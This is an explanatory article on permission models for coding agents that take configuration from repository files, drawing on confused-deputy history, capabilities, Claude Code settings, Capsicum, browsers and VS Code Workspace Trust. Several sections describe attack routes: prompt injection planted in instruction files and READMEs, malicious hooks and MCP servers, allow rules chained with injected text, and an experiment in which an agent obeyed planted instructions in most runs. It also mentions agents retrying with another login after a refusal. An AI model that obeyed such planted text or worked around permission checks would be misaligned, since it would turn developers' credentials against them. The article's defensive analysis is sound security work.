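# Ambient authority and permission models for coding agents configured by repository files

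## Where a coding agent's authority comes from

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work inside an existing project. It reads and edits source files, runs tests and often commits the result. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The language model can only produce text. Some of that text takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a shell command or fetch a web page. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, loads files, applies permission rules, runs the tool calls and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next call.

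The harness often runs on a developer's own machine, with the developer's account, keys and network connection. It also takes part of its configuration from the repository it works on, the folder of project files that a team shares through a version-control system such as git. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, as it stood in October 2026, advises teams to commit a settings file so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments). But developers also open repositories that strangers wrote, so it matters how much of the developer's authority a stranger can use through those files.

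### Power that comes with the account

Mainstream operating systems decide most file accesses based on the account that started the program. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the code-security company Semgrep, gives the example of Microsoft Word, which can save a document because its user may write to that file. By the same rule, Word could encrypt the user's disk or delete the user's tax returns. This kind of power is called ambient authority, and a program can use it just by naming a resource, because of who runs the program, without presenting a specific grant.

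Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, lists what an agent's tools inherit in this way: credentials in environment variables or mounted secrets, the right to run commands and change files, a network connection that may reach internal services, and the ability to alter shared state such as a database. Goel, who works at Microsoft, has cloud-hosted agents in mind. A laptop typically adds SSH keys and whatever logins the developer has left open. He models an agent as a tuple

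A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the execution environment and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises, on his account, when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and flows out through the tools in T, above all when untrusted input influences the calls.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule is hard to apply to coding agents because nobody knows beforehand which permissions a task will need. Fixing one failing test may turn out to require a new package, a running database and yesterday's logs. An agent's permissions also grow with every MCP server, a helper program or service that gives the agent tools through the Model Context Protocol. An agent connected to servers for files, a database, email and a shell holds the permissions of all four, or filesystem ∪ database ∪ email ∪ shell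 in Semgrep's notation, so text in an incoming email can set off a shell command.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic account of inherited power going wrong is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. It needed its own permission to write there, so the operators gave it a home files license, which let a program write to files in its home directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed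 the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system correctly checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. It could not check whose purpose the write served, because the request contained only a file name. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

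Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing to write to SYSX fails because that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and because somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing to write to BILL protects only one of several sensitive files, and the compiler would need a new version whenever the operators added another. Hardy's most useful observation is that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the operators granted the license. Similarly, harness code that harmlessly loads a project's preferences can become dangerous when a later release adds a preference that starts a program.

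Tymshare patched the system by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing for each request whether to act on its own license or on the user's authority. Under the user's authority, the write to BILL would correctly fail. The patch did not generalise, because some applications needed more than two authorities and files were not the only resource that needed protection. By the time Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

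His preferred fix was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises a stated use of it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user who cannot write to BILL has no capability for BILL to pass on, so the trick fails and the compiler needs no list of forbidden names. The idea was already older than his proposal, and Habitat Chronicles (2017) identifies a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn as its probable origin.

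An access control list, the usual alternative to capabilities, is kept with each file and lists the accounts that may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the common picture of lists and capabilities as two views of one table, with users as rows and files as columns, hides a difference between them. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name from a shared namespace, and the authority to use the file is recorded separately, with the file. Any program can use the name, and the system matches it to whatever authority that program happens to have. A capability both identifies the file and carries the authority to use it, a property the paper calls "No Designation Without Authority".

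Miller and colleagues add that access lists in practice identify subjects by user account, because someone has to maintain the lists and accounts are few and stable. Every process that an account starts therefore counts as the same subject, whereas capability systems treat each running instance as a separate one. This difference matters even more for coding agents, because the operating system on an ordinary laptop does not distinguish a developer's editor from the developer's agent, or a command the developer asked for from one that a stranger's README prompted.

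Capabilities also allow attenuation, which means passing on less authority than one holds. In Semgrep's example, someone who can read and write a whole filesystem builds a wrapper that can only read one subdirectory, then passes on the wrapper. Parts of this tradition now appear in everyday systems, such as Capsicum on Unix and the permission manifests of browser extensions. Hardy warned, though, that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Coding agents run on those traditional mechanisms, so his warning applies to any attempt to retrofit capabilities.

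### Three kinds of repository file

Repository files differ in which component acts on them, and that determines what a hostile version can do.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and Claude Code's CLAUDE.md contain plain-text instructions for the model, such as "use tabs" or "run the tests before you finish". The harness loads these files for the model to follow, but they don't control the harness itself. Anthropic said in October 2026 that instructions in CLAUDE.md shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

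Anyone who can shape what the model tries already has a good deal of influence. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model reads, so that it acts for the person who planted them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. He argues that the comparison with older injection attacks misleads people. A database can keep commands and data apart, because a parameterised query guarantees that the engine never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such partition, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but designers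 who use a language model can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit the damage.

In the CV example, the model treated data as an instruction. Instruction files make the problem worse because the agent loads them as instructions, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still follow a stranger's AGENTS.md.

Goel built a minimal agent with five tools on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios without defences. The agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs. It behaved unsafely in every run of the scenario about secrets in environment variables, and in 40% of runs of another scenario it used the shell when plain file tools would have been enough. Ten runs per scenario of a purpose-built agent reveal little about how often a commercial product would comply, but they show that instructions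 in a text file can reach inherited credentials through an agent without a software bug.

The harness applies permission settings without consulting the model. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool call run without asking the user, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Without any rules, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions* in May 2026, shell commands and file edits needed approval, but reading files did not. Permission settings do not start tool calls; an allow rule only removes the approval prompt that a later matching call would otherwise trigger.

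Such rules apply only to access that the harness can detect. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2026 that Claude Code's file rules fall short of complete mediation, the principle that a system checks every access, by every route, each time. A rule against reading a secrets file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Stopping the script requires a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files, network and processes a program can reach.

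The harness applies definitions of hooks, MCP servers and environment variables through the operating system. A hook definition contains a command line, which the harness passes to the operating system when the hook is triggered. The operating system then starts a process under the user's account. A local MCP server starts in much the same way, but its process keeps running and offers tools. An environment variable doesn't start a process itself, but it can change which program a later command finds, or which server that program contacts. A hook can run without any tool call from the model, so even a model with excellent resistance to prompt injection doesn't protect users against a malicious hook.

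A file's name doesn't reliably show which of these kinds it contains. Claude Code's `.claude/settings.json` can hold permission rules, hooks and environment variables, so a reviewer who thinks of it as a permissions file and skims it may miss a command.

### Which setting wins

A harness collects settings from several places, called scopes, and needs an order of precedence for when they conflict. The table gives the order that Anthropic documented for Claude Code in October 2026, highest precedence first. The last column matters most when the repository comes from a stranger.

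| Scope | Where the value lives | Can a commit to the repository change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | A file, device policy or web console that the organisation controls | No |
| Command line | The `--settings` option, for one session | No |
| Project local | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | Only if someone commits the file, which normally stays out of git |
| Shared project | `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Yes |
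| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` in the home directory | No |

The shared project settings file overrides the user's own. For most settings, this is what a team wants. The project's choice of model replaces a personal default, and a developer who disagrees can override it in the local file. For settings that affect security, the same order works against the user. Claude Code has a setting that turns off all hooks, but Anthropic warns that putting it in user settings is not enough before a non-interactive run in an unfamiliar repository, because the project file can turn hooks back on. The user has to pass the setting on the command line, which takes precedence over any file in the repository.

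Other rules modify this order of precedence. Lists merge, so a project can add allow rules but cannot delete the user's deny rules, and a deny rule from any scope overrides an allow rule from any other. Some keys have no effect in a repository file; Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists the files in which each key works. Since version 2.1.257, a project file can no longer select Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the permission prompts. Anthropic notes that before that version the value took effect from any file. For a few restrictive keys, the harness accepts a stricter value from a lower-precedence file even when it conflicts with the organisation's managed setting, including one key that stops the agent's file tools from reading outside the working directories.

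Most of these exceptions lean the same way. A low-ranking file may tighten the limits fairly freely and may loosen them only under conditions.

### One small repository, traced

Suppose a web project contains three configuration files. `CLAUDE.md` contains a request that the agent run the tests before it finishes. `.claude/settings.json` has one allow rule for the command `npm test` and one deny rule against reading `.env`, the file where the project keeps its passwords. `.mcp.json` defines a local MCP server that lets the agent query a test database. A developer clones the project and starts an interactive Claude Code session in its folder. This example assumes that Claude Code behaves as Anthropic documented it between June and October 2026.

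The trust prompt appears first. It lists the allow rules the folder would add, and the user chooses whether to trust the folder. The deny rule already applies because it can only restrict, but the allow rule takes effect only if the user trusts the folder.

After the developer accepts, they must separately approve the database server in its own prompt, as Anthropic described in June. The harness then starts the server process, which holds the developer's ambient authority. The server can read the developer's SSH keys and open network connections even if the model never calls one of its tools. Claude Code's permission rules govern the model's calls to the server, but not what the server's own code does in the background.

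`CLAUDE.md` has been in the model's context since the session began but has not yet led to any action. The developer asks for a bug fix. The model edits a file, and the developer approves the edit when the harness prompts for approval. The model then follows `CLAUDE.md` and produces a tool call for `npm test`. The harness checks the call against the rules, finds the allow rule and runs the command without prompting the developer.

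`package.json`, another file in the same repository, defines the command line that `npm test` runs. The developer approved only the name, and whoever can edit `package.json` decides what it refers to. As with Hardy's compiler, designation and authority come from different places. The test process runs under the developer's account and opens files directly instead of through the harness, so it can open `.env` even if a deny rule covers that file.

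If a stranger wrote all three files, the server definition would be the most direct route of attack, because it runs a process of the attacker's choosing once the user accepts two prompts. The text in `CLAUDE.md` lets the attacker influence what the model attempts, but the user is still asked before any shell command outside the harness's read-only set runs. The allow rule alone only removes that question. Combined, the text can lead the model to attempt a command that the rule then lets run without asking the user, with no hook or server involved. Goel lists this sort of combination as a separate risk category, in which individually safe steps become dangerous when chained.

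### Who the attacker is

The attacker in this setting can only get files into the repository, with no login on the machine, no malware already there, and no way to alter the harness or the user's own settings. Goel makes nearly the same assumptions, with agents that are benign but fallible and attackers who reach them only through untrusted input, including repository content. He also assumes that the surrounding systems work as designed, which is too generous for coding agents. The harness parses files that the attacker wrote, and if it performs its checks in the wrong order, a command can start before the user has answered any prompt.

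Files arrive by three routes. When a developer clones a stranger's repository, the attacker controls every file from the first session. The second route is a pull request, a proposed change to a project the developer already works on. Claude Code ties the user's trust to the root of the git repository, as Anthropic explained in October 2026, and it reloads changed settings files during a session. A pull request can therefore bring new settings into a folder that the user already trusted because of its earlier contents. The third route, a dependency, is someone else's package that the project uses, and it gives the attacker less control over configuration. Claude Code takes hooks and most other project settings only from the `.claude` folder of the directory in which the session runs, so a settings file inside a package has no effect there. Text in the package's documentation or code comments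 still reaches the model whenever the agent reads it.

A developer who clones a malicious project and runs its build executes the attacker's code even without an agent, which limits what any defence can promise. But running a build is a deliberate act, and a careful person reads the code first. Looking through an unfamiliar folder used to be safe, and developers now often have an agent do it. If opening the folder starts a program, or something the agent reads leads it to run a command, the attacker's code runs before anyone has decided to run it.

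### Requests and grants

David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly to repositories, the rule would stop agents from doing most coding work. A stranger has no rights on the developer's machine, so an agent that had read a stranger's README could no longer run a test. Products use a weaker rule that distinguishes between two things a configuration file can do.

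The same text can be a request for permission in one file and a grant in another, depending on who was able to write the file. An explicit grant is a permission that the user or administrator gives for a stated action and resource, stored where the repository cannot change it. Anything the repository supplies, such as a setting to run a command without asking or to launch a server at start-up, can be at most a request. It takes effect safely only after someone with authority over the machine has turned it into a grant.

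Claude Code's documentation comes close to making this distinction. Anthropic writes that allow rules in a project's settings file "grant capability", so they take effect only after the user accepts the trust prompt, while deny and ask rules apply at once. "Capability" has a looser meaning here than in Hardy's sense, because an allow rule is a pattern that the harness compares with command text and doesn't refer to any particular program or file. On this reading, the committed rule is a request that becomes a grant when the user accepts it, and the harness records the acceptance in the home directory, outside the repository's control.

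It is harder to tell whether a standing approval comes from the user or the repository. When a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`. Inside a git repository, that file normally sits at the root, among files a stranger can supply. The file counts as the user's own because Claude Code keeps it out of git, but an attacker can commit a file with the same name. Claude Code therefore uses git to check whether the repository tracks the file. If it does, Claude Code treats the rules as the repository's and doesn't apply them until the user trusts the folder. Because running git in an unfamiliar directory can execute commands that the directory supplies, Claude Code also waits for trust before running this check. Until then, except in the user's own configuration directory, it treats the local file's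 rules as requests, like the repository's.

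## How operating systems and browsers grant authority

Operating systems and browsers have long run programs written by people the user doesn't know. Several give these programs much less authority than the user has, and they differ in who can grant more and how.

### Capabilities

Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 MIT design, for computers that ran many people's jobs at once, gives each computation its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records whether the computation may read it, write it, or run it as a program. The system maintains the list, and a process in the computation uses an entry by giving its position number. The process cannot reach an object that is missing from the list because it has no number that refers to it.

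*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the standard formulations of least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults, the last of which means that a system refuses access unless something permits it. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before access, which gives a person an occasion to judge whether the access is needed. A trust prompt is a prescript, and its value depends on whether anyone makes that judgment.

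Miller and colleagues compare ambient authority to a door that needs no key and opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Requiring programs to select a key helps, but they must also keep track of what each key is for, because a program that tries every key it holds until a door opens can still be a confused deputy. A coding agent makes the same mistake when it is refused with one login and retries with another.

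In their analysis, least privilege requires a system to treat each running program separately and to set permissions for individual files as they are created and deleted. The Unix feature called POSIX capabilities does not meet the second requirement, despite its name. It divides the administrator's power into a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine.

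Miller and colleagues show how to revoke a capability, which critics had claimed was impossible, even though the holder keeps the reference. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, where each name stands for a program or object. Alice creates two linked forwarders, F and R, gives F to Bob and keeps R. Bob's messages to F pass through R to Carol. When Alice disables R, Bob still has F, but neither F nor any copy Bob passed on can reach Carol. A harness could use the same arrangement to give an agent a database connection for one task and cut it off afterwards.

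A 1984 paper by Boebert also objected that capabilities leak, because a program could write one into shared memory, where a program with different clearance would pick it up. Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, and a program can pass a capability only to a recipient it can already reach. The objection does apply to the credentials agents usually have. An access token in an environment variable is a string, and a model that has read it can copy it into a file, a commit message or a web request. To give a coding agent the protection of a real capability, the harness would have to keep the token and show the model only a label for it.

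Semgrep has proposed something close to this for A2A, a protocol through which agents call one another. An agent asked to summarise quarterly reports would request read access to one folder for a few minutes. The server would issue a capability covering only what the agent requested, what the server offers and what policy allows, and the agent would have to cite that capability in each later call. If a report contained an instruction to delete files, the agent might try to obey, but the server would reject the call. This is a vendor's design sketch without test results. Its protection also depends on when the agent makes the request, because an agent that has already read a hostile file may ask for too much, in which case only the policy limits what it gets.

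### Capsicum and tcpdump

Pure capability systems never displaced Unix or Windows. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) instead added capabilities to Unix, in a prototype based on FreeBSD. It builds on the file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to a file it has opened. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A program can derive a new capability from one it holds, but the kernel enforces attenuation by rejecting any right that the original lacked.

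The second part of the design is capability mode. A process enters it with a single system call and can never leave, and every process it starts inherits the restriction. In this mode the process cannot open files by their ordinary paths, look up other processes or contact network addresses of its choice, but it can still use the descriptors it holds. If one of them refers to a directory, the process can open files beneath that directory but cannot use an absolute path or a path containing `..`, the notation for the parent directory. The designers rejected blocking `..` only at the top of the permitted directory, because two cooperating processes could rearrange the directories during the check and escape.

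Watson and colleagues demonstrate the method on tcpdump, a utility that captures network traffic and prints it as text. Its parsing code had a long history of vulnerabilities, and it reads packets that strangers can send. The program first compiles the user's filter and opens the capture device, which requires ordinary authority, and then reads and prints packets in a loop. Watson and colleagues added two lines just before the loop to put the process into capability mode. If an attacker then takes over the parser with a malformed packet, the process can use only the resources it already holds.

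When they inspected the running tcpdump process, they found that it still had full access to the user's terminal, including key presses. It didn't need that much, so they restricted the terminal input to a status query and the outputs to writing. A trace then showed that host name lookups had stopped working. The lookup library reads its configuration file only when a program first needs a name, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode. They switched to a resolver that passes lookups to a separate local service.

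The developers missed a dependency even in a small program with a predictable job, and a coding agent's needs are much harder to list in advance. The Capsicum version of the compression tool gzip is a better model for an agent. A process with ordinary authority opens the input and output files and passes only those two descriptors to a restricted worker, which does the risky parsing. The change added 409 lines, about 16% of the source, and at first the worker used the wrong compression level because the developers had forgotten to pass it that setting. A harness could likewise be the only process with the user's authority and open files for a restricted tool process as each task requires.

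Where Capsicum checks rights and how much each permission covers are both relevant to coding agents. Capsicum checks rights in the kernel function that turns a descriptor number into an open file, and the developers changed that function's definition so that the compiler would flag any code that had skipped the check. Rules that match the text of a shell command against a pattern have no single point that every access must pass through. A 2025 talk at BSDCan, a conference for developers of BSD systems, compared Capsicum with mechanisms that group privileges, so that a program that needs one must take the whole group. Permission to run shell commands is a very large group of this kind.

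### Choosing a file as the grant

When a web page requests a file upload, the browser opens a selection window that the page cannot control. The page receives the file the user picks but cannot browse the rest of the disk. The browser does not need to ask for permission separately, because picking the file both identifies it and authorises its use, as a capability does.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extends this principle to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources that belong to the user. The operating system supplies buttons called access control gadgets, which applications embed in their own screens. Each gadget connects to a resource monitor, a privileged program with sole control over a resource such as the camera. When the user clicks the camera gadget, the monitor gives the application permission to take a picture. Depending on the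 gadget, the permission can last for one use, for a session or permanently.

The click counts as evidence of intent only if the user saw the real button and pressed it. The kernel therefore stops an application from drawing over a gadget, and activates the gadget only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. The delay prevents an application from sliding the button under a finger that is about to tap something else. The kernel also accepts clicks only from physical input devices. Clicking a fake gadget drawn by an application grants no access, even if the fake is convincing.

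Roesner and colleagues built a prototype and ran user studies with 139 and 186 participants, which indicated that the design matched people's expectations better than existing systems did. They exclude from their scope the risk that the content a user selects is itself malicious, and coding agents are exposed to this risk. A developer who opens a folder in an agent has chosen material to read and edit, but has not selected any command stored there. Opening the folder is therefore no evidence that the developer wants such a command to run. By the logic of the file picker, the harness could treat opening the folder as permission to read it, but would need a separate action from the developer before starting the folder's hooks or servers.

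### Origins, forged requests and extensions

Browsers run untrusted code and separate it by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read another origin's pages or stored data. Browsers also grant permissions by origin. If a user lets a video-call site use the camera, the browser records the decision for that origin in the user's profile, where the site cannot edit it. Other sites still need the user's permission.

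An origin identifies who controls a server, but it doesn't guarantee what the server will send later. A site that an attacker takes over keeps its camera permission. A folder path is an even weaker basis for trust, because it shows where the files are on the developer's disk but doesn't identify who wrote them.

Miller and colleagues counted the web among the systems where confused deputies were common, and cross-site request forgery is the best-known case. A hostile page causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site, such as a bank where the visitor is logged in. Browsers traditionally attached the bank's cookies, including the one that identifies the logged-in session, to every request to the bank, whichever page caused it, so the bank received the attacker's instruction with a valid login. The same-origin policy kept the hostile page from reading the bank's reply, but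 the bank had already carried out the instruction.

Banks and other sites responded by putting an unpredictable token in their own forms and rejecting requests without it. The hostile page cannot read the token, so it cannot compose an acceptable request. Browsers later let sites withhold cookies from requests that other sites cause, and in 2020 Chrome began applying a form of this restriction by default. Both fixes add information about where a request came from that the cookie alone did not provide. Command-line tools on a developer's machine mostly lack this information. Once a cloud provider's tool has stored a login, it uses that login for any command it receives.

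Browser extensions need more power than web pages, and they request it in a manifest, a file shipped with the extension. The manifest lists the browser functions and sites that the extension wants to use. The browser shows warnings for the more serious entries, which the user must accept to install the extension. After installation, the browser refuses any function that the manifest does not list. Roesner and colleagues object to showing users such lists, but they consider a declared maximum useful because it limits the damage if an attacker compromises the program.

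Extension updates usually install without asking the user. If a new version requests access that would trigger a further warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, while Firefox holds back the update and leaves the old version running. Because the browser compares permissions and not code, an extension that can already read every page may become malicious through an update that requests no new permissions. Chrome's narrower `activeTab` permission gives an extension temporary access to the current page when the user invokes the extension, much like an access control gadget.

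A project settings file could work like a browser extension's manifest, with the harness holding back any hook, server or allow rule that the user had not yet accepted. However, the browser enforces limits on the functions named in an extension manifest, whereas a hook's command can do anything the user's account can do. The hook's text may also stay the same while the script it calls changes, so the harness would have to compare the script as well to detect the change. To limit what the hook can do, the harness would have to run it in a sandbox.

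### Deno and permissions from the command line

Deno runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside the browser. By default, a program in Deno cannot read or write files at will, use the network, see environment variables or start other programs. The person who runs it adds permissions on the command line, for example `--allow-read=./data` to let it read one folder or `--allow-net=example.com` to let it contact one host. In an interactive terminal, Deno can also prompt for a permission when the program attempts something it isn't allowed to do. A deny option overrides an allow option. The program's author cannot change the starting permissions in the source code.

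Typing long lists of permission options is tedious, so many people use the option that allows everything. Deno 2.5, released in September 2025, let authors define permission sets in `deno.json`, the project's configuration file. A set takes effect only when whoever runs the program activates it, with `-P` for the default set or `-P=<name>` for another. This keeps the request for permissions in the project file separate from the grant on the command line.

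However, the grant refers to the set by name, and the project controls which permissions that name covers. A developer who reads a set in March and uses `-P` in June, after pulling new commits, approves whatever the file then contains. Deno has no equivalent of the held extension update at this point. Someone running an unfamiliar project can avoid the problem by writing out the permissions in full, but loses the convenience the sets were meant to provide.

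The limits of Deno's model also apply to agents. A program allowed to start other programs can escape its restrictions, because Deno does not confine those other programs. Modules that run in the same thread share one set of permissions, so a dependency has the same access as the main program. `deno task` runs command lines stored in the project file, which may include the option that allows everything, so a developer who uses it to start a stranger's project lets the stranger choose the permissions.

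### How well people consent

Extension warnings, permission prompts and trust prompts all rely on a person reading and understanding them. Early Android versions relied on this heavily, listing an application's permissions once, at installation, and making the user accept the whole list or give up the application. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people noticed the list, understood it and acted on it. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed and observed another 25 in a laboratory.

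In both the laboratory study and the survey of Android users, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed, and only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The laboratory sample is small (17% of it is about four people), and the survey's attention figure is self-reported, but the two methods gave nearly the same result. The participants were ordinary phone users, and a developer is better placed to understand a prompt about shell commands. That understanding doesn't help someone who accepts the prompt unread, though, and the Android study gives no reason to expect much attention to a prompt that people must answer before they can do what they want.

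Asking for permission later, when the program needs the resource, gives the user more context. Apple's iOS already did this in 2012, but Roesner and colleagues argued that the question seems pointless when the user obviously wants the access, and that people learn to dismiss such questions. *How To Ask For Permission* (Egelman, Finifter and colleagues, 2012) proposed guidelines for choosing a suitable mechanism for each permission. A preliminary evaluation on a smartphone platform indicated that users would see fewer warnings, which should leave them less used to clicking through them.

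Android 6.0 moved its more sensitive permissions to runtime requests in 2015. Users could then refuse one permission and keep the application, or withdraw a permission later. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study, recommends that applications use a resource after a related user action wherever possible. It suggests that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for resources that people mostly use interactively. For background use, it recommends a separate authorisation, which may work best when the application starts.

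Hooks and local MCP servers resemble background use because they run at set points in the harness's operation, not when the user asks for something. By that reasoning, they need their own approval. Ordinary tool calls are harder to classify because they follow from a user's request, but the model chooses them, and one bug fix can involve dozens. Asking the user to approve each call risks the habituation that Roesner and colleagues describe, while asking once for the whole folder resembles Android's installation screen. The designs in the table reduce the number of prompts by deciding more permissions in advance or by treating something the user does anyway as approval.

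| Design rule | Existing example | Equivalent for an agent configured by repository files |
|---|---|---|
| A reference carries its own permission | Capabilities, Unix descriptors under Capsicum | The harness passes a tool an open file or directory, without the rest of the account's access |
| A program gives up authority before it reads untrusted input | tcpdump in capability mode | The harness fixes the session's limits before it parses any repository file |
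| Authority can only shrink when a program passes it on | Capsicum's lists of rights | Hooks, MCP servers and subordinate agents receive part of the session's permissions at most |
| The user's choice of a resource is the grant | File picker, access control gadgets | Opening a folder permits reading it; starting its programs takes a separate act |
| A login alone does not prove who wanted the request | Tokens against cross-site request forgery | A tool with a stored login requires evidence of the user's request before it makes a consequential change |
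| The author requests and the user grants | Extension manifests, Deno's `-P` | Project settings list what they want, and the harness stores the user's answer outside the repository |
| A wider request reopens the question | Held extension updates | After each change to the files, the harness holds new hooks, servers and allow rules until the user accepts them |
| Background use needs its own approval | Recommendations for Android | The user approves hooks and servers separately from the tool calls that serve a request |

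## Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code, or VS Code, is Microsoft's free code editor. Coding agents run inside it, and AI editors such as Cursor and Amazon's Kiro build on its source code. In 2021, Microsoft added Workspace Trust in version 1.57, which lets the user decide whether to trust the people who wrote the contents of each folder. Until the user says yes, VS Code keeps the folder in Restricted Mode, which turns off many features. Claude Code and other agents have similar trust prompts, so Microsoft's five years of experience with Workspace Trust are useful evidence about all of them.

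### Why Microsoft asked about folders

In *Workspace Trust*, a post on the VS Code team's blog, Dias (2021) responds to users who could not see why a text editor needed such a feature. He explains that the editor was already running code from the projects people opened. A project can define a task that runs before debugging starts, and the task can do something unrelated to the build. A project can also contain its own copy of a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes and style, and a small edit can make the editor load that copy instead of the one the developer installed. Some settings contain the path of a program, so whoever writes the setting chooses which program runs. In each case the editor uses the developer's authority to act on a name that the repository supplied, much as Hardy's compiler did, and no bug is involved.

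Microsoft first dealt with these routes one at a time. The extension for Jupyter notebooks warned that embedded JavaScript could run. The extension for the linter ESLint blocked the whole window with a dialog, because its vulnerability took effect as soon as the project loaded. Dias calls this approach "Whack-a-Mole". Users had to answer several slightly different questions, none of which covered the whole project, and the team had to add another each time somebody found a new route.

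The team then tried to replace all of these with a single quiet one. At first, VS Code opened folders in Restricted Mode, marked this with an icon, and asked for trust only when a feature needed it. People ignored the notification and did not see the icons. Dias reports that participants in user studies thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. Microsoft therefore chose a large dialog that appeared as soon as someone opened a new folder. The dialog also let people trust the parent folder, so that they would see it less often.

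Microsoft has since partly returned to its earlier design. According to the November 2026 version of VS Code's documentation page *Workspace Trust*, new folders open in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner across the top and no dialog. Dias had set up his own editor this way in 2021. The banner is harder to miss than the early icons, and VS Code now asks for trust when the user tries to open a terminal or start a task. The page gives no usage figures, so it is hard to tell whether people still mistake Restricted Mode for a fault.

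### What Restricted Mode switches off

VS Code keeps a list of trusted folders. If a developer clones and opens an unfamiliar project, and neither its folder nor any parent folder is on the list, the project opens in Restricted Mode. The developer can still read and edit every file. The table shows how Restricted Mode affects the features that could run the project's code, as Microsoft documented them in November 2026.

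| Feature | How a project could use it | What VS Code does in Restricted Mode |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Text in any file may steer an agent that can run commands | Does not run agents |
| Terminal | A shell may load files from the current folder when it starts | Asks for trust before opening one |
| Tasks | Definitions in the `.vscode` folder start scripts and programs | Asks for trust before listing or running them |
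| Debugging | A debug session can launch programs | Asks for trust before starting a session |
| Project settings | Some contain the path of a program | Ignores the project's values for those settings |
| Extensions | Some run a program that project settings or files point to | Disables or limits those that have not declared full support |

If the developer cancels one of these questions, the folder stays in Restricted Mode and the action does not happen. Accepting turns on everything in the table at once, so the developer cannot allow only the terminal. However, a separate setting lets terminals open in Restricted Mode without the question. Microsoft offers it for people who have configured their shells not to run a folder's code automatically.

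Microsoft did not write most VS Code extensions and cannot know what each does with a project's files, so it relies on each extension's developer to declare in the manifest whether the extension works fully, partly, or not at all in Restricted Mode. The built-in PHP extension declares partial support, and in an untrusted folder it ignores the project's setting for the location of the PHP program. If a developer declares nothing, VS Code treats the extension as unsupported and disables it in Restricted Mode, which is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Users can override the declaration for a particular extension, though Microsoft warns that the developer may have had a good reason for it.

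The arrangement relies on extension authors getting both the declaration and the code behind it right. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists a 2026 flaw in a spell-checker extension that decided whether a folder was trusted by reading a setting the project itself could supply. The setting defaulted to "trusted", and the extension did not check a project's claim to be trusted until version 4.5.4.

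Microsoft also warns that Workspace Trust cannot stop a malicious extension from ignoring Restricted Mode. Restricted Mode leaves VS Code with all of the user's authority and relies on each feature to check a flag before using it. Any feature that omits the check runs as if the folder were trusted. By contrast, when tcpdump enters Capsicum's capability mode, the kernel takes authority away from the process. The single question spares users from deciding about each feature, but Microsoft's programmers and extension developers still have to add the check wherever it is needed.

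Coding agents do not run in an untrusted folder, even if the user opens it in VS Code's separate Agents window, which shares the trust decision. Microsoft blocks them because an agent may pull any file into its context, which creates a risk of prompt injection. It advises users to stay in Restricted Mode until they have reviewed the project for malicious content.

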